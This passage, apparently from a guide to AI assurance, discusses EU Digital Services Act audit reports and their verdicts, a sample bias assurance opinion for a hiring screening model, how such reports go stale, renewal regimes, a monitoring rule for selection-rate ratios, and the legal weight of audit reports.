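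The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has produced many public reports that use these forms. Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the result. The audits cover topics such as illegal content, advertising and the protection of children. They show what happens when a law requires a firm opinion about complicated software, though they do not test hiring tools.

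The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires auditors to work to reasonable assurance, which it defines as high but not absolute. Auditors give a verdict of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each obligation, and one negative verdict makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor chooses any samples without interference from the platform and must justify their size. The published report includes the contract between the auditor and the platform, so readers can see what the auditor agreed to do.

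Google's (2025) report on Google Play shows the usual layout. It opens with the company's statement about its compliance, followed by the accountants' assurance report and appendices on the tests. A bias report could use the same order, since it makes clear which claims are the developer's and which are the auditor's.

For the second round, published in late 2025, KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) covers 23 services. Nineteen received a negative overall opinion, one a positive one and one a positive one with comments. Facebook and Instagram received none. The verdicts on individual obligations look far better:

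| Verdict on an obligation | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

Both sets of figures can be right because one negative verdict is enough to make the overall opinion negative. If an audit covered 30 obligations and each had an independent 6 per cent chance of a negative verdict, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.94³⁰, or about 84 per cent. "Negative" also covers very different results. *From regulation to reality*, an article in Compact on the first round, reports that negative opinions included both adverse and qualified ones. A reader who wants to know how bad a platform is therefore has to read the separate verdicts. The most common failing in 2025 was in telling people promptly what had been decided about content they had reported and how to challenge the decision. On this, 43 per cent of reports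 had a negative verdict.

The percentages in the table add up to 100 for each year, so they apparently leave out obligations on which the auditor declined to conclude. There were many of these in the first round. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) lists 14 provisions that the accounting firm EY left without a conclusion in its audit of Facebook. EY's reason was that the European Commission was investigating the platform and might have contrary evidence. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that the auditors' industry group had recommended this approach. Albert suspects that firms also fear liability if the Commission later disagrees with them.

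The regulation allows an auditor to omit a conclusion if the auditor explains why. But an investigation is a weak reason to do so, since the auditor can judge the available evidence and state that the regulator may have more. EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully. FTI Consulting audited X, which was also under investigation, and reached conclusions, some of them negative.

X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on the disputed obligations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion where the Commission was investigating. KPMG found no negative conclusion on any single obligation in BDO's report, yet the overall opinion was negative because of the investigations. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion for the same reason. X's negative opinion is hard to reconcile with the regulation, which bases a negative opinion on at least one negative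 conclusion.

Auditors do not always lose a client they criticize. In the third round, whose reports were still coming out in December 2026, FTI rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row (Scott and Jahangir, 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*). Pornhub still refused to introduce age checks across its site.

Holznagel's other main criticism concerns the criteria. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded legal interpretation, so EY audited against the text of the law and Facebook's own definitions. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as within 72 hours. The regulation is partly responsible, because it bases the criteria on information that includes the platform's benchmarks. In the screening case, a developer could define "fair" as a ratio of at least 0.6 and receive a positive opinion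 with reasonable assurance. Publishing the definitions at least lets outsiders criticize them, which Holznagel counts among the audits' benefits.

In its report on YouTube, EY gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", partly because algorithms may contain their programmers' biases. KPMG and Deloitte made similar exclusions in their audits. KPMG found no negative verdicts in 2025 on the rules for recommender systems, which choose what users see, but this is weak evidence about how the systems behave if the auditors excluded their operation. Solarova and Pecher (2026), who examined audit reports on three rules about algorithms, note that little is known about how well such audits ensure compliance.

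The fall in negative verdicts from 11 to 6 per cent may mean that platforms have improved, but it may also partly reflect the obligations that auditors skipped. KPMG, which counted the verdicts, also audits some of the platforms.

These audits will soon cover a language model product, ChatGPT, which the Commission designated as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. Under the regulation, the first audited period starts four months after the notice of designation and the report is due within a year of that start, so ChatGPT's first audit should be complete by about December 2027. An auditor who copies EY's exclusion would not have to reach a view on how the model treats different groups.

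### A one-page opinion

For the screening model, the auditor first has to deal with the 500 applicants who did not state their sex. If the employer's statement covered all 2,500 applicants, the missing answers could reverse the result, and the auditor would probably have to disclaim. The employer and the auditor therefore agreed before the count that the statement would cover only people who stated their sex. The opinion could then read:

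> Independent assurance report to the employer
>
> Conclusion: We have reasonable assurance that the employer's statement is correct. From 1 to 31 March 2026, among applicants for its warehouse jobs who stated their sex, the model passed women at no less than 0.8 times the rate for men.
>
> Model and use: Version 3, with a pass mark of 60, decides which applications go on to a recruiter. We attach the digital fingerprint of the file.
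>
> Data: We took all 2,500 decision records for March from the employer's system ourselves, compared their number with the confirmation emails sent to applicants, and checked every record.
>
> Result: The model passed 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, an impact ratio of 0.8. For similar applicants in future, the 95 per cent interval is 0.73 to 0.88. We therefore give no assurance that the ratio will be at least 0.8 in other months.
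>
> Missing records: Another 500 applicants did not state their sex, and 225 of them passed. Depending on who they were, the women's pass rate among all 2,500 was between 0.53 and 1.30 times the men's.
>
> Not examined: We did not test whether the model selects suitable workers, whether its explanations are faithful, or how it treats people by age, ethnicity or disability. We did not look at other jobs, or at filters applied after the model's decision.
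>
> Independence: The employer chose and paid us. Our fee did not depend on the result and makes up 2 per cent of our income.
>
> Expiry: Do not use this report as evidence about current decisions after 31 March 2027. Stop earlier if anyone retrains or replaces the model, changes the pass mark, the application form or the software that reads it, or uses the model for other jobs, or if the monitoring rule in the appendix raises an alarm.
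>
> Signature, place and date: 20 April 2026

The count for March will still be correct in ten years, but over time it will lose its value as evidence about the model's current decisions. An expiry date is worth including because, under the IAASB standard, auditors have no duty to run further tests after they date the report. They must respond only if they learn of something that would have changed it.

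The developer's marketing department might prefer something shorter.

| Marketing sentence | Why the evidence does not support it |
|---|---|
| "Independent auditors confirm that our AI treats women and men equally." | Men passed at 50 per cent and women at 40 per cent. The auditor confirmed a limit of 0.8, which is not equality. |
| "Meets the four-fifths rule in your company too." | The records come from one employer, one kind of job and one month. Even for similar applicants, the true ratio could be as low as 0.73. |
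| "Audited, explainable and compliant with the EU AI Act." | The auditor tested no explanations and gave no legal opinion. |

The developer could safely print this instead: "An independent auditor found that version 3 passed 400 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men who applied for warehouse jobs at one employer in March 2026." This wording is dull, but a buyer can use it. Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broad endorsement when the audit did not cover the major risks.

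### How a report goes out of date

The ratio of women's to men's pass rates can change while the model stays the same. Suppose version 3 passes 60 per cent of women with warehouse experience and 20 per cent of those without. In March, 500 of the 1,000 women have experience, so 300 + 100 = 400 pass. In September, a recruitment campaign attracts beginners and only 250 of 1,000 women have experience, so 150 + 150 = 300 pass. If men pass at 50 per cent in both months, the ratio falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

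Changing the pass mark can have a similar effect. If 450 men and 315 women scored at least 65 in March, raising the mark from 60 to 65 would lower the ratio to 0.7. The employer can make this change in the settings without the developer knowing.

Retraining produces a new model, but if version 4 of a hiring model learns from how well recent recruits did their jobs, its new data includes nobody whom version 3 rejected. If version 3 was wrong about the 600 women who failed in March, that data contains no evidence of it. The mistake can therefore survive retraining, and it may get worse because the employer now has fewer examples of similar women.

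The change can be larger if the product runs on someone else's language model and the vendor switches to a newer one. In the hiring tests by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men while most newer models favoured women. After a switch, an old report might be wrong even about the direction of the bias, although the vendor's instructions and the recruiter's screen are unchanged. An undisclosed switch has the same effect and is harder to notice.

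### Rules for renewal

Under the EU's AI Act, renewal depends mainly on whether the system has changed. A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that alters its intended purpose, or one that affects its compliance and that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

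A developer could therefore describe monthly retraining in its original documentation and keep retraining without a new assessment, as long as each version stays within that description. Replacing the underlying language model would be harder to present as a planned change. An employer that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties. For hiring tools, though, the provider again carries out the new assessment alone, so the rule does not add an outside check.

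*Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2026) describes a three-year cycle for *ISO/IEC 42001* management system certificates, with surveillance audits in the first two years and recertification in the third. Surveillance audits are smaller visits to check that the system still works. Certifiers may also require notice of changes between audits. *Changes that affect the certificate*, from the healthcare certification body AACI, requires organisations to report changes that might affect the certificate so that AACI can review them. This works only if the holder recognises an important change and reports it.

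AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), requires much more frequent testing. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, third parties must test at least every three months for harmful outputs, including bias, offensive content and deception. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced that it would pair AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's examination of a company's controls in areas such as security and privacy. The partners call this the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

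Pairing SOC 2 with the quarterly tests makes sense because SOC 2 can show whether the company controls who changes its software, while the tests show how the agent behaves. But "bias" is only one item on a list of harmful outputs. A tester could pass the screening agent because it never insults women when provoked, even though it sends far fewer women than men on to the recruiter. A buyer should ask whether the tests measured selection rates.

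If a developer releases a version every month and the tester comes once a quarter, two out of three versions may go untested. Buyers should therefore ask for the date of the latest retest and the versions it covered, as well as the certificate. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* reasonably argues that a new certification earns credibility only through repeated scrutiny. The SOC 2 criteria may also change. The AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026).

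| Evidence | How long it lasts | Checks in between | What can end it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU declaration for a hiring tool | No fixed limit | The provider's own monitoring | Substantial modification |
| EU certificate from a notified body | Up to four years, or five for AI in products | Audits of the provider's quality system | Substantial modification |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Three years | Surveillance audits in years one and two | Changes the certifier considers serious |
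| New York City bias audit | One year | None | Nothing in the law |
| DSA audit | One year | None | Nothing in the audit rules |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One year | Third-party tests at least every three months | Depends on the certifier's terms |

None of these rules would catch September's beginners, because neither the model nor the company changed. The employer has to watch for that itself.

### A monitoring rule

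With 1,000 men and 1,000 women a month, the employer could use two alarms:

- Each month, divide the women's pass rate by the men's. If the result is below 0.70, stop relying on the report and investigate.
- Each quarter, do the same with all three months together. If the result is below 0.75, commission a new test.

The limits are set below 0.8 because the ratio varies by chance. If the true ratio stays at 0.8, the monthly alarm will go off falsely in about 0.4 per cent of months and the quarterly alarm in about 1.3 per cent of quarters. Together, they should give the employer a false alarm in fewer than one year in ten.

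| True ratio | Chance of the monthly alarm | Chance of the quarterly alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| 0.77 | 3% | 19% |
| 0.70 | 50% | 99% |
| 0.60 | 99.6% | Almost 100% |

The rule detects September's fall to 0.6 within a month and a fall to 0.7 within a quarter. It is poor at detecting a drift to 0.77, so a year without an alarm does not prove that the ratio is still at least 0.8. Tighter limits would detect small changes sooner, but they would also cause more false alarms.

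A smaller employer needs different limits, because with only 100 men and 100 women a month, the quarterly alarm would go off by mistake about 24 per cent of the time. It could combine its counts with those of other users of the same model, but it would also have to compare each company's results, since pooled figures can hide a problem at one of them.

The employer should also record the share of applicants who leave the question about sex blank. If it rises from 20 to 40 per cent, a steady ratio is weaker evidence than it was in March. Resubmitting the same 300 test applications every month, as described earlier, checks for the other possibility, that someone has changed the model.

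### The legal effect of holding a report

Most of the law on this question is older than AI, and it differs between countries. In the EU, the strongest legal benefit comes from harmonised standards. Autischer and colleagues explain that a system certified to such a standard is presumed to conform to the matching requirements of the AI Act, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. An authority then has to show why the system falls short. An ordinary bias audit does not create this presumption.

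Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect, would have gone further by offering a defence to companies that both found and corrected a violation through their own testing or review and followed a recognised framework for managing AI risk, such as ISO/IEC 42001 together with NIST's framework.

In a US discrimination case, a report's contents matter more than its existence. If an applicant shows that a hiring method disadvantages women, the Civil Rights Act lets the employer defend the method by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The one-page opinion above would not help with that defense, because the auditor did not examine whether the model selects suitable workers. A validation report that compared scores with later performance in the warehouse might help.

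A report can also be used against its holder. Under the California employment regulations described earlier, a bad result that the employer ignored may help an applicant's case. If a developer advertises equal treatment but its own audit records rates of 50 and 40 per cent for two groups, the audit is evidence that the advertisement is misleading.

Some US companies have their lawyers commission tests so that they can keep the results confidential. They generally cannot then show a court the favourable results and withhold the rest. Avoiding tests altogether is also risky, because in California the absence of tests is relevant too. An employer that tests, acts on what it finds and records both is in a better position than one that only tests or only acts.

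Under the DSA, the Commission bases its fines on its own findings, and Albert describes the published audits as part of the factual background. The Commission can therefore fine a platform that received a positive audit opinion, and a negative opinion does not by itself lead to a fine.

A rejected applicant can use the figures in a report as evidence against the employer. Suing the auditor is much harder, because she probably never saw the report and the auditor addressed it to someone else. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a company's auditors owed no duty of care to an investor who had relied on the published accounts to buy shares. The employer has a better claim because it has a contract with the auditor.

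The closest European case concerns breast implants. The French manufacturer PIP secretly filled implants with industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, was certifying its quality system. A German patient sued TÜV, and in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017) the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, but had to act on any sign that they might not comply. The court left it to national law whether patients could claim damages from the notified body. Under the AI Act's present rules, no notified body examines hiring tools, so a rejected applicant in the EU would not even have a notified body to sue. A buyer could improve the applicant's position by having the contract name applicants among the people entitled to rely on the audit, though many auditors would charge more for that or refuse.
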